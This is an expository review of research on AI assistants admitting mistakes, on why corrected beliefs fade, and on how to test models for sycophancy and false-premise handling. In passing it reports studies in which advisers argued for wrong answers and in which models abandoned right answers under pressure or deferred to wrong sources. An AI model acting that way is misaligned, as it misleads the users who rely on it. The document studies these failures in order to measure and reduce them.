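Users often can't tell how reliable an assistant is. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people 30 difficult questions about science, logic and probability, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. The table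 shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer in that last conversation, by the adviser's record and whether participants had learned the right answer after each question.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
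| 3 | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

The figures are lower in the third experiment because the adviser was arguing against the right answer that each participant had given most confidently. Without feedback, people followed an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row about as often as one that had been right four times (38% and 48%, a difference that was not statistically significant). During the first four conversations, they accepted false answers less often than true ones, but their doubts about one answer didn't make them more cautious about the next.

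The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. In the first conversation, 83% of people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer, compared with 50% of those who disagreed with a human. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advice starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

These conditions were harsh, because people usually find such questions difficult and the researchers had told the adviser to be as persuasive as possible, even when defending a wrong answer. But people often ask assistants about things they don't know, and may never find out whether the advice was right. An admission of a mistake is then one of the few pieces of feedback they get.

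Telling the user that an earlier answer was wrong might be weaker feedback than the kind in these experiments, where the researchers supplied the right answers. Even with that feedback, 61% of people in the first experiment still followed an adviser after learning that it had been wrong four times. Some of Sen and Lee's participants became more confident after an admission. One wrote, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew". Yet the researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so neither was evidence of how often Drew made mistakes or how many it would catch.

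Admissions can be a poor guide to reliability outside the laboratory too. Suppose one assistant makes ten mistakes in a hundred answers and admits five, while another makes two and admits none. The first is more open, but it leaves five mistakes uncorrected, compared with two for the second. Someone who judged them by their admissions would rely more on the less accurate one. A developer could also make an assistant seem trustworthy by training it to admit trivial mistakes.

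If people abandoned an assistant whenever it admitted an error, developers would have a reason to train assistants to keep quiet about their errors. That is why the goodwill Drew kept after correcting itself is valuable.

Preserved trust can be a success or a hazard, depending on what people trust the assistant to do. A user who learns about the misread rent can reasonably trust the assistant to admit errors it finds, while becoming warier of the figures it takes from documents. The admission has worked if they check the next figure, but it has made them easier to mislead if they check less than before because the assistant seems so honest. Both outcomes could produce the same general rating of trustworthiness, so Sen and Lee's result doesn't show that Drew's participants ended up with the right amount of trust.

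Some people drew the wrong conclusion from the correction. One took it to mean that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". But a correction in one conversation doesn't normally carry over to the next, so an assistant shouldn't promise that an error won't happen again. If it has saved a corrected note, it can tell the user that instead.

### Choosing an apology

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies in short scenes about a user called Alice. A chatbot gave her the wrong time for a booking, cited a research paper that didn't exist, or suggested nursing and teaching when she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. Each time, Alice noticed the problem and the chatbot apologised before putting it right. The apology was either rote (just "I'm sorry"), explanatory, which also gave a cause for the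 mistake, or empathic, which acknowledged how the mistake might have affected her.

People preferred the explanatory apology overall, and by a clear margin for the booking. For the stereotyped career advice, they preferred the empathic apology, partly because the explanatory one blamed the chatbot's training data, which some people read as an excuse. They had no clear favorite among the three apologies for the invented paper.

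The quality of the explanations may account for some of this. For the booking, the chatbot said it hadn't allowed for the time difference, which helps Alice work out what else might be wrong. For the invented paper, it said that it makes mistakes because it generates responses from patterns in its training data. That is just as true of its correct answers, so it doesn't help her work out which other answers to doubt. The chatbot didn't suggest in any of its apologies that she check the other references it had given her. It offered a new paper, and in the script Alice replied, "Yes, that sounds right." A real user who had just caught an invented reference should look up its replacement.

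Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apologies people liked, not whether the apologies changed people's beliefs or their reliance on the chatbot. The participants were reading about someone else's problem, but the reasons they gave for their preferences are still useful. When people rejected an explanatory apology, their most common complaints were that it contained unnecessary information (19%) or made excuses (12%). Of those who chose the rote apology, 61% liked that it was short and direct. Some people found the empathic apologies insincere or grovelling.

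For a factual error, one "sorry" and a specific cause are probably enough. An assistant should give a cause only if it has evidence for it. Models can easily produce a plausible reason for a mistake, and an invented reason would be a second false claim.

### An example: the misread rent

Suppose the assistant has redone the budget with the right rent of £950. A vague apology might read:

> I'm so sorry for any confusion! Some of the figures I gave you earlier may not have been completely accurate. Thank you for your patience, and please let me know if you'd like me to go over anything again.

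The user can't tell from this which figures were wrong. Kan and colleagues tested a similarly vague correction in the minibus story, and it worked no better than no correction. The user also has to ask for the right figures, even though the assistant already has them.

The assistant could instead change its answer without mentioning the mistake:

> With rent of £950, you'll have £250 left each month. After the £200 loan repayment, it will take you 18 months to save £900 for the holiday.

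Every figure here is right, but the user has no reason to connect them with the earlier ones. They might not notice the change, and could go on telling friends that they'll have the money in six months. If they do notice, they may wonder whether the old answer or the new one is the mistake. They also won't know that the email to the landlord is wrong, or that they should be more careful with other figures from the lease. A full admission could read:

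> Sorry, I got your rent wrong earlier. It's £950 a month, not £850. I misread the lease, and the £850 figure doesn't appear anywhere in it. That leaves you £250 a month, not £350. You can still afford the £200 loan repayment, but you'd have only £50 a month for the holiday, so saving £900 would take 18 months instead of six. I've corrected the budget, my saved note and the draft email to your landlord. If you've already sent the email, I can write a short follow-up. I've rechecked the other figures I took from the lease, and they were right. I'd suggest checking the rent yourself on page 2 before you sign anything for the loan.

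In the first paragraph of the correction, the assistant states what was wrong, what is right and why the mistake happened. If it gave the wrong figure from a lease, the most it can say about the cause is "I misread the lease", because it can compare its earlier figure with the document but may not know why it misread it. It shouldn't blame a blurred scan unless it has checked that the scan is blurred.

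The second paragraph explains the effects. A user who learns that the rent was wrong may assume that everything based on it was wrong too, so the paragraph states that the loan is still affordable. It also repeats the old figures next to the new ones, so that the user can recognise and replace any old figures they have written down or passed on.

The assistant asks the user to look at page 2 because it has now given two different figures for the rent, and the user would otherwise have to trust it about which is right. The request is for one check, where a mistake would do the most harm, and is harder to ignore than "Please verify all important information."

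The assistant should admit the mistake at the start of its reply, before it answers the user's latest request. If the mistake has already done harm, the assistant should also acknowledge that and turn to what the user can do about it. For example, if the user has booked the holiday, it could add, "I know you booked this because I said you'd have the money in time, so let's check whether you can still change the dates."

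The wording also has to match how sure the assistant is. If it only suspects a mistake, perhaps because it can no longer open the lease, a confident admission could lead the user to replace a right figure with a wrong one. It would do better to say, "I gave your rent as £850, but I can't confirm that now. Could you check the figure in your lease before you rely on the budget?"

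## Keeping the correction from fading

A user who accepts a correction today may believe the falsehood again in a month, and the assistant will rarely find out. Most experiments don't detect this either, because they test people right after the correction. But the debunking dialogues that still worked after two months show that fading isn't inevitable.

### Measuring the drift

Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2023), in *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, asked 612 Americans to rate 16 false and 16 true claims from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). Then 410 of the participants read a correction of every false claim and a confirmation of every true one. The corrections averaged 57 words. Each repeated the claim, said it was false, cited a reputable source and explained what was wrong with it. The other 202 read nothing. Everyone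 rated the claims again immediately and a month later, and those who had read the corrections also said whether the researchers had presented each claim as true or false.

To measure how much of a correction's effect had worn off, the researchers used an index:

*b* = (*d* − *i*) / (*p* − *i*)

Here *p* is a person's belief before the correction, *i* is their belief just after it, and *d* is their belief after the delay. Suppose someone rates a claim 7 before the correction, 2 just after it and 4 a month later. The correction lowered their belief by 5 points and 2 of those points later came back, so *b* is 2/5, or 0.4. A score of 0 means the whole drop lasted, and a score of 1 means none of it did. If the final rating had been 8, *b* would be 1.2, and the person would believe the claim more than they did at the start. About 78% of participants scored between 0 and 1, 12% scored below 0 because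 their belief had kept falling, and 10% scored above 1.

The index measures what share of the drop was lost, not how large the drop was. Someone who goes from 7 to 6 and then back to 6.4 also scores 0.4, although the correction hardly worked on them. The index also doesn't account for what would have happened without a correction. In one experiment in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had read a false claim and a fact-check rated the claim 1.92 on average in an immediate test and 3.82 in a delayed one. But among people who had read only the claim, the average was also higher in the delayed test (5.06, compared with 3.88), so the benefit of the fact-check shrank only from 1.96 points to 1.24, a loss of a little over a third.

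### Forgetting a correction or failing to think of it

People can start believing a false claim again because they forget the correction, or because they remember it but no longer find it convincing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues could distinguish these causes by comparing what people believed with what they remembered. The table shows how often people who had read the corrections believed a false claim, and what they remembered about it.

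| | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Believed the false claim | 11.7% | 27.4% |
| and remembered that it was presented as false | 7.0% | 6.2% |
| and thought it was presented as true | 4.1% | 15.6% |
| and weren't sure how it was presented | 0.6% | 5.6% |

The share of cases in which people remembered the correction but rejected it stayed about the same, while the share in which they believed the claim and misremembered it as true almost quadrupled. By the end, in 57% of the cases where someone believed a false claim, they thought the researchers had told them it was true. Of those who thought a claim was true after a month, 78% had correctly remembered it as false on the first day.

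The study's best-known result is that memory for the correction explained 66% of the variance between people in belief regression (*b*). That figure estimates what perfect measures would show. The observed correlation was 0.58, which by itself would explain about 34%, but both measures were noisy, and the researchers calculated that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only 0.72. Dividing 0.58 by 0.72 gives about 0.81, and squaring that gives the 66%. The result doesn't prove that people forgot the correction before their beliefs regressed. Someone who has started to find a claim plausible again may guess that the researchers presented it as true. The order of the belief and memory questions made no difference, which is reassuring, but a claim's plausibility could affect both answers in either order.

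In two sets of experiments in Poland, corrections became less effective over time even though people still remembered them. In the experiments by Buczel and colleagues on warnings and alternative explanations, people relied more on the falsehood after seven days. The same thing happened in *How do forewarnings and post-warnings affect misinformation reliance?*, where an early warning had helped at first. Buczel and colleagues propose calling this "reliance regression" because people went back to using the falsehood in their reasoning, which may not be the same as believing it.

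These results conflict less than they seem to. The American participants had to keep track of 32 claims, whereas experiments like the Polish team's typically have a single correction to remember, so forgetting could have a much larger effect in the American study. The two teams also measured different things. Someone who remembers a correction when asked about it may not think of it when asked why the fire spread so quickly. Forgetting can matter in stories too. *You don't have to tell a story!* reports that corrections of invented events had less effect on people's reasoning after a delay, and that average memory scores fell from 0.81 to 0.62 over the same period.

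Users who have forgotten a correction need to hear it again, while those who remember it but don't think of it need a cue when they are about to rely on the false claim. An assistant usually can't tell which problem a user has, but briefly restating the correction at that moment would help with both.

### Showing the false and true versions together

Some corrections are easier to remember than others. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed people true and false headlines laid out like social media posts. A false headline might say that the price of gasoline had risen 25% in the first half of 2018, when it had risen 15%. People then saw one of three corrections: the false version labelled as false, the true version labelled as true, or the false version followed by the true one. They rated the headlines immediately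 afterwards and again after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

In the immediate test, corrections that repeated the false version, either alone or with the true version, lowered belief in the false headlines by about the same amount. Corrections that gave only the true version lowered it less. After both a week and a month, people who had seen the two versions together believed the false headlines least. The false version alone still lowered belief more than the true version alone after a week, but not after a month. All three formats still left belief lower than no correction did.

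Seeing both versions also made people more likely to be certain later that a headline had been corrected. Belief in the headline stayed low when people continued to remember the correction, but went back to about where it had started when they remembered it on the first day and not a month later.

When people never recognised the correction, belief ended above its starting level after a month with the false version alone, and at both delays with the true version alone. This is weak evidence of a backfire, because these cases were selected for the correction's failure to register, and repeating a headline can make it seem truer whether or not anyone corrects it.

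Showing both versions had a modest advantage (a *d* of about 0.2 over the next best format), and some of it could have come from extra reading time. People who saw both versions had 16 seconds to read instead of 8. Wahlheim and colleagues had tried 16 seconds for a single headline in a pilot study and found that people got bored. But an assistant can show both versions with very little extra text. "Your rent is £950, not £850" is two words longer than "Your rent is £950", and it gives the user a chance to recognise the old figure when they next see it.

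Assistants usually have to correct a falsehood after the user has seen it, which seems to be a good time to do it. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, people who saw a "false" label during or after reading a headline believed the headline less a week later. A label shown beforehand had no detectable effect on belief in false headlines.

### Repetition and reminders

The evidence that repeating a correction keeps it from fading is weaker than one might expect. Dartmouth's *Fact Checks on COVID-19 Misperceptions Need Boosters* (2022) describes a study in which fact-checks immediately reduced false beliefs about the virus, but the effect didn't last. Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, concluded that false claims need repeated debunking. But the study had already tried repetition, and Wahlheim and colleagues report that repeated corrections reduced false beliefs for a time, with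 the improvement disappearing at longer intervals.

*One Dose Is Not Enough* suggests that repeating a correction does more to preserve its effect than to increase it. The researchers showed people "Mythbuster" infographics from the World Health Organization. A second infographic kept the benefit of the first without adding to it. When people saw the misinformation again instead, the benefit was short-lived. An assistant's user may also see the misinformation again by going back to the website where they picked it up, and the assistant won't know.

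A reminder can help a correction last without repeating all of it. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song (2026) ran two experiments with 6,983 participants. In the first, people saw fact-checks of real claims about American politicians, and the effects had largely faded two weeks later. The second used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and the other about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. After the fact-checks, some people received "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*. The effect weakened after about five to seven days without reminders, but people who received them were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

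This fits the Polish results well, because a reminder that adds no facts can bring back a correction only if people still have it in memory. Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from a research group connected with the study, likewise describes the truth as not necessarily forgotten but no longer "top of mind". The reminders may also have worked by making people warier of political claims in general, in which case they would help less with beliefs about flu or rent. Two weeks is also a short time, since someone who gets flu once a year needs the correction to last until next winter.

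Research on inoculation, which prepares people for misleading messages in advance, has compared different kinds of reminder. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments. The last tested a short video about emotionally manipulative language, with 2,220 participants. About nine days later, some of its viewers saw a second video. The table shows how much better viewers were than a control group at spotting manipulative posts a month after the first video.

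| Second video | Effect after a month (*d*) |
|---|---|
| None about misinformation | 0.23 |
| The original again | 0.25 |
| A warning about the threat of misinformation | 0.26 |
| A review of how to spot the technique | 0.44 |

In Maertens and colleagues' study, watching the original again improved people's scores on a memory test at least as much as the review did, but it hardly improved their ability to spot manipulation. This complicates their conclusion that memory matters most and that a good booster strengthens it. Perhaps the review was simply a better lesson. Either way, an assistant that needs to repeat a correction should probably restate the useful part rather than paste in its earlier reply or issue a general warning about misinformation.

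### What an assistant can do that a fact-check can't

Unlike a fact-check, which is the same for every reader, an assistant can ask users what they understood and notice when the subject comes up again. None of the experiments above tested an assistant doing this, so the evidence for each practice below is indirect.

To check understanding, the assistant can ask the user to put the point in their own words. Recalling a text can improve memory for it more than spending the same time rereading it, according to earlier research summarised in *The Potential Benefits of Truth Checking as a Learning Activity* (Arcos, Hausman and Storm, 2023). Being tested may also prolong resistance to misinformation. *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* describes an experiment by Maertens's team in which the benefits of a 15-minute game wore off within two months,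 but lasted three months if people took repeated tests.

An assistant can check whether a correction has worked by asking a question that moves the task forward. After explaining that antivirals, not antibiotics, are the medicine to ask about for flu, it could offer to help with the call to the pharmacist and ask, "What are you planning to ask for?" If the user says "something like amoxicillin", the correction hasn't worked, and the assistant can try again. Most adults would find it patronising to be tested directly with a question like "Now, can you tell me why antibiotics don't work on flu?" A tutor has more freedom to ask outright, because a student expects to be tested.

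**Returning to the point when it next matters.** Suppose the same user writes ten months later that the whole family has flu and asks for a shopping list. The assistant could include this:

> I've left off antibiotics, since they don't work on flu. Antivirals work best in the first two days, so if you want to try them again, I'd call the pharmacist today.

A reminder given just when the user might act on the old belief takes two sentences and puts the false and true versions side by side. The closest thing researchers have tested is accuracy reminders, which they sent as part of an experiment whether or not people had a decision to make. A reminder tied to a decision should work better if the main problem is that people don't think of the correction, though this is a prediction rather than a finding.

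To return to a correction in a later conversation, the assistant needs a saved note of what is true and when it would matter, such as "Antibiotics don't treat flu. Mention if the user asks about flu medicines." A note that records only "User believes antibiotics cure flu" could be out of date as soon as the user accepts the correction, and might lead the assistant to lecture someone who no longer believes it. Such notes can also reveal a lot about a person's health or politics, so users should be able to see and delete them, and to turn off note-taking.

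Even accurate reminders have drawbacks. At the end of the month-long study by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, people believed the corrected claims about 27% of the time. If an assistant reminded everyone after a month, nearly three in four reminders would go to someone who didn't believe the claim, although a few of those people would be unsure and might welcome the reminder. This is a good reason to wait until the subject comes up. Repeated reminders could also make people too sceptical. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* found that fact-checks, media-literacy lessons and news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims in the United States and Poland, but in most cases also lowered belief in true ones.

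Reminders do more harm when the correction was wrong. In the earlier example, only 30% of the checker's corrections were right, so if an assistant repeated them all, most of its reminders would reinforce mistakes. An assistant should therefore recheck a saved correction before using it, and discard it if the user has since given good evidence against it. Once the user has shown that they remember the point, or has said they don't want to hear it again, the assistant should remind them only when a mistake could do serious harm.

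### Correcting a claim without teaching the skill

Even a lasting correction may not make the user better at judging the next false claim. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, people judged whether four news headlines with images were real or fake, discussed them with GPT-4o, and judged them again. GPT-4o could search the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items on their own.

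Discussing an item with the model raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But people's unaided accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. The whole decline came from fake items. People recognised real items about as well as before, so they hadn't simply become more likely to call everything real.

Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that people came to depend on the AI. The study can't establish that because, as they acknowledge, it had no group that judged news for a month without AI. People may have grown bored with the task by the third session, or the later fakes may have been harder to spot. The unaided test also came straight after as many as 36 rounds of conversation, nine for each item, so people may have done worse because they were tired.

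The judgments people made at the start of each session, before any help that day, are a better guide to lasting skill. Their accuracy was 6.8 points lower in week four than in the first session, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise). The study is therefore stronger evidence that people learned little than that the AI made them worse. Even the first conclusion assumes that their accuracy would have stayed about the same without the AI, because the study had no comparison group.

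One participant said the AI had checked the sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process". An assistant might avoid this by asking questions that lead the user to the answer. In an exploratory analysis, users who were asked more guiding questions tended to judge fake items better on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), but slightly worse while the AI was helping. The analysis covered 21 conversational strategies, and the 0.29 correlation only just reached statistical significance, so it could easily be chance.

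Guiding questions would be an irritating way to correct someone with flu who wants to know what to take. They make more sense when the user wants to learn to check claims alone. If a user asks whether a photograph is genuine, the assistant could say what it found and then show how to trace the image to its first appearance, so that the user can try the next one without help.

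## Testing whether corrections hold

Many tests of corrections have gaps like the missing comparison group in the study by Rani and colleagues. A correction can look effective even though people's ratings would have fallen without it, and a model can look honest only because every simulated user in the test was wrong.

### Comparison groups for people

A full test on people needs three groups: one that never sees the falsehood, one that sees it without a correction, and one that sees it and then gets a correction.

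Suppose people read a story and answer inference questions about it. Those who never met the falsehood refer to it 0.5 times on average (*B*), because a few guess it by themselves. Uncorrected people refer to it 3.0 times (*M*), and corrected people 1.5 times (*C*). The share of the falsehood's influence that remains after the correction is:

(*C* − *B*) / (*M* − *B*) = (1.5 − 0.5) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 40%

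A researcher who left out the group that never saw the falsehood would see references to it fall from 3.0 to 1.5 and conclude that half its influence remained. One who left out the uncorrected group would see only that corrected people mentioned the falsehood three times as often as people who never saw it, and might decide that the correction had failed.

*Did he or didn't he?* reports an experiment in which the same retraction looked more complete on one measure than on another. Three groups of about 100 people read statements about a fictional man called John. One group read that he had kicked his dog in the head, another read this and then a retraction, and a third read something neutral instead. The accusation raised scores on the inference questions by 4.22 points out of 7, of which 0.49 (12%) remained after the retraction. The accusation also lowered ratings of John's likeability by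 1.51 points, of which 0.31 (21%) remained.

In another of the paper's experiments, an accusation that John had had an affair with his best friend's wife lowered his likeability by 0.74 points, and 0.15 points of that drop remained after the retraction. That is 20%, almost the same share as in the dog experiment, but this time the remaining difference wasn't statistically significant, and the paper describes the retraction as fully effective. However, an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter, was inconclusive. Evaluators should therefore report the remaining share with a confidence interval and not treat a non-significant difference as proof that nothing remained.

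The share means little when the falsehood had hardly any effect before the correction. If *M* were 0.7 and *B* 0.5, a change of only 0.1 in *C* would move the share by 50 percentage points.

To test how well a correction works, researchers can compare people who saw a falsehood and its correction with people who saw only the falsehood and people who saw neither. They can assign people to all three groups at random only if they control who sees the falsehood, which usually means inventing it. When users already hold a false belief, such as that antibiotics cure flu, researchers can randomise only the correction. They can then measure how much the correction lowered belief, but not how much of the falsehood's influence remains, because people who never believed it differ from those who did in other ways, such as medical knowledge.

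### Belief ratings and inference questions

As in the warehouse experiments, people can answer a direct question correctly and still use the falsehood in their reasoning, because a question that requires inference doesn't remind them of the correction. Someone might say it's false that antibiotics cure flu, then tell a friend with flu to take some leftover amoxicillin. Asking what the friend should take is therefore a better test of an assistant's correction than asking whether antibiotics cure flu.

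People may also mention a falsehood in an inference answer because it is a natural guess, as clogged vents were in the laundromat story. The group that was never told the falsehood shows how often this happens. Inference questions should come before belief ratings, because a rating question has to state the falsehood and may remind people of its correction.

Open questions need clear rules for scoring. In *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, Connor Desai and Reimers (2018) gave 78 people an online version of the warehouse story. They counted an answer if it said or strongly implied that the paint and gas had contributed to the fire. "Gas cylinder explosion" counted, but "a lot of flammable things in the shop" didn't, because the paper in a stationery warehouse is also flammable. Two people scored every answer independently and agreed 88% of the time. Kan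 and colleagues counted only unambiguous references to the falsehood, and agreement in one experiment reached 98.7%. A strict rule makes scoring more consistent but misses people who only hint at the falsehood.

Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but they have to list the falsehood as an option. Seeing it could lead people to choose it because it looks familiar, or remind them that it was wrong. Open-ended questions avoid both problems, though some people will skip them or type very little.

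### Allowing for time

A corrected belief can change for reasons that have nothing to do with the correction, so some people should answer the same questions at the same times without receiving one. Researchers call this a test-retest control. Suppose two groups rate a false claim from 0 to 100 on three occasions:

| | Before | Just after | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| With correction | 70 | 40 | 52 |
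| Without correction | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Effect of correction | – | 28 | 16 |

The effect shrinks from 28 points to 16, a loss of 43%. The belief regression index, which ignores the uncorrected group, is similar here, at 40%. But if belief in the uncorrected group had risen to 80 by the end, perhaps because of a news story, the effect would have stayed at 28 points, while the index would still have shown a 40% loss.

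A control group also prevents false reports of backfire. In one experiment by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, an average of 12.65% of people had raised their rating of a false claim by at least two points out of ten three weeks after reading a correction. Among people who read no correction, 24.03% raised their ratings by as much, so the increases in the first group aren't evidence that the correction backfired.

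Rating a claim twice can change how much people believe it, even without a correction. Average belief in the false claims rose slightly in the uncorrected group (*d* = 0.22), probably because people had seen them before. To allow for this, Swire-Thompson and colleagues also compared the corrected group's final ratings with the uncorrected group's first ratings, and found that the corrected group still believed the claims much less.

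Researchers should also test the groups over the same period and assign people to them at random. Swire-Thompson and colleagues collected data from the two groups in their first experiment at different times, and used random assignment only in their second. Jones and colleagues also ran their first tests with and without feedback at different times, and had to repeat the comparison with random assignment.

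*Correcting vaccine misinformation* offers a good basic timetable, with the same questions asked before the correction, immediately after it and a week later. It also used several questions for each belief, which makes the results less noisy. A test after a month would be a useful addition, because one format's advantage over another can disappear by then. In the experiments by Wahlheim and colleagues, labelling only the false version of a headline worked better than labelling only the true one after a week, but not after a month. Ideally, half the participants would skip the immediate test, since answering it may help people remember the correction.

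Long delays make a study more expensive because an effect that has faded takes more people to detect. The number needed is proportional to the inverse square of the effect's size, so detecting a 16-point effect takes about three times as many people as detecting a 28-point one. Some participants will also drop out, as 8% and 12% did over three weeks in the two experiments by Swire-Thompson and colleagues. If people who resented the correction are more likely to leave, it will look more durable than it was.

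### Testing models on both sides

A model needs tests in which it should change its answer and tests in which it shouldn't. Imagine 100 questions that a model answers correctly before the user insists on a wrong answer without giving any evidence, and another 100 that it answers wrongly before the user provides good evidence for the right one. Three imaginary models might score as follows:

| Model | Keeps right answers despite insistence | Corrects wrong answers given evidence | Overall |
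|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Never gives way | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Weighs the evidence | 90% | 85% | 87.5% |

If a developer tested only how models respond to good evidence, a model that always changes its answer when challenged would get a perfect score. Most of the pushback tests described earlier have the opposite flaw, since a model can do well on them by never changing its answer.

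The same applies to premises, since a model that objects to every premise catches every false one. It also applies to withdrawn support. Park and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 69.9% on their candidate puzzle, a figure that doesn't show that the models had trouble mainly with answers that should have stayed the same.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) shows how a one-sided test can mislead. Models were given multiple-choice questions, half of which they had first answered correctly and half incorrectly. Then either the user or a source described as trustworthy suggested a wrong answer if the model had been right, or the right answer if it had been wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and the source's 27% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's 78% of the time and the source's 98% of the time. Opus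 looks far less sycophantic if only the user's suggestions are counted, but it was also far less likely than Sonnet to adopt the source's.

These averages mix good changes with bad ones. A model that accepted every right suggestion and rejected every wrong one would score 50%. Opus scored 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of the trustworthy sources' right suggestions. Sonnet scored 98%, so it accepted at least 96% of their wrong ones. Opus was too stubborn and Sonnet too trusting, and a test that measured only deference to users would have revealed just one of these problems. When Shapira and colleagues instructed models not to be sycophantic, the models also followed trustworthy sources less.

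A model can reason well and still follow a trustworthy source to a wrong answer, though. Shapira and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a change of answer by the evidence the model had at the time, because good evidence sometimes supports a wrong answer. Test designers should therefore decide how strong each piece of evidence is before they see any replies, and report results for strong and weak evidence separately.

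A test shouldn't present strong evidence only when the model is wrong, or a model could score well by giving way whenever the user cites something. The test should also challenge some right answers with citations that are irrelevant or don't support the user's claim, and some wrong answers with objections that offer no evidence but ought to prompt a recheck. The wording of the challenges should match whether the model is right or wrong. Kumar and Chopra used the same note in two versions of a question, changing only whether it endorsed the right answer or the wrong one.

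It's also easy to accidentally include evidence in an objection that is supposed to have none. *Pander Score* (2026) describes three precautions: choosing questions on which users are unlikely to have information the model lacks, writing prompts that avoid new evidence, and filtering out prompts that still contain it.

### Rates to report

A single score for "handling corrections" would combine errors with very different costs. These five rates keep them apart:

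| Rate | Number of | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Missed premises | Replies that leave the premise unchallenged | Questions whose answer depends on a mistaken premise |
| False alarms | Replies that challenge the premise | Questions with a sound premise |
| Right answers abandoned | Right first answers the model gives up | Right first answers that meet an objection without evidence |
| Wrong answers corrected | Wrong first answers the model puts right | Wrong first answers that meet good evidence |
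| Later use | Replies that use the corrected fact | Later tasks that depend on it |

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure "regressive sycophancy", and a change from a wrong answer to a right one "progressive sycophancy". The second term is confusing because the change may be what the user needs, so plain descriptions are safer.

Developers also need to know how soon a model gives way. The average turn at which it does so can mislead, because it can leave out conversations that end before the model gives way. Suppose one model gives way in 10 of 100 conversations, always at turn 2, and another in 90 of 100, always at turn 10. Such an average would make the second model seem to hold out five times as long. A better measure is the share of conversations in which the model has given way by a certain turn, as Tang and colleagues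 reported for *SPINE*. By turn 10, this would be 10% for the first model and 90% for the second. Developers should also count replies that quietly drop a correction separately from those that endorse the falsehood, and measure how many turns a model takes to accept good evidence.

To measure later use, testers can return to the fact after a change of subject. In the budget example, the user might ask twenty messages later whether they can afford a £300 course, without mentioning the rent. Another request could assume the old figure, since the *STALE* experiments found that models had most trouble with outdated facts when the user assumed they were still true. Some tasks should depend on conclusions that the correction didn't change, such as the loan still being affordable, to catch a model that discards too much.

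Each test needs several runs because a model's replies vary. If the tester looks only at the most likely reply, a model that gives way 20% of the time will appear never to give way, according to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026). The study therefore took 20 replies to each question.

### Checking scripts, judges and simulated users

Developers can't read every reply, so they use other models to write objections, play users and judge the results. Errors these models make in any of these roles can be mistaken for behavior of the model being tested.

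**Scripted objections.** SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, found that models gave way more often to objections made before their answer than to objections made after it. But in the mildest versions, the early objection named an answer, while the later one only asked whether the model was sure. When Gupta and colleagues changed the later objection to name an answer too, models followed the user 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points more often than when it didn't. In three of five comparisons, models then gave way more often to the later objection than to the early one.

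Naming an answer in the objection had both harmful and helpful effects. Qwen2.5 3B abandoned 43.5% of its right answers when the objection named a wrong one, up from 18.5%, but it also corrected 77.8% of its wrong answers when the objection named the right one, up from 12.1%. All the models in the study were small, so the size of these effects may not carry over to leading assistants. Testers of those assistants should still check that nothing else in the wording has changed before crediting a difference to one feature of a script.

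An AI judge that usually agrees with people can still overstate a low failure rate. Suppose a judge catches 90% of real failures but also flags 10% of good replies. If a model fails 5% of the time, the judge will report 14%, and about two-thirds of the replies it flags will be fine. For a model that fails 2% of the time, it will report nearly 12%, so a large difference between the two models almost disappears. A checker that flags too many sound premises causes the same problem.

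For the same reason, simple agreement with human raters can be misleading. If 90% of replies challenge the premise, a judge that says "challenged" every time will agree with people 90% of the time while detecting nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A useless judge has a kappa of 0, and a perfect one has a kappa of 1. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 replies without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. The judge's kappa with the majority of the four was 0.70, compared with an average of 0.63 between pairs of people. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority makes fewer erratic choices than an individual, so it doesn't show that the judge was as reliable as a person. It would be fairer to also compare each person with the majority of the other three. Where all four people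 agreed, the judge's kappa was 0.93, so most of the disagreement was over replies that people also found hard to classify.

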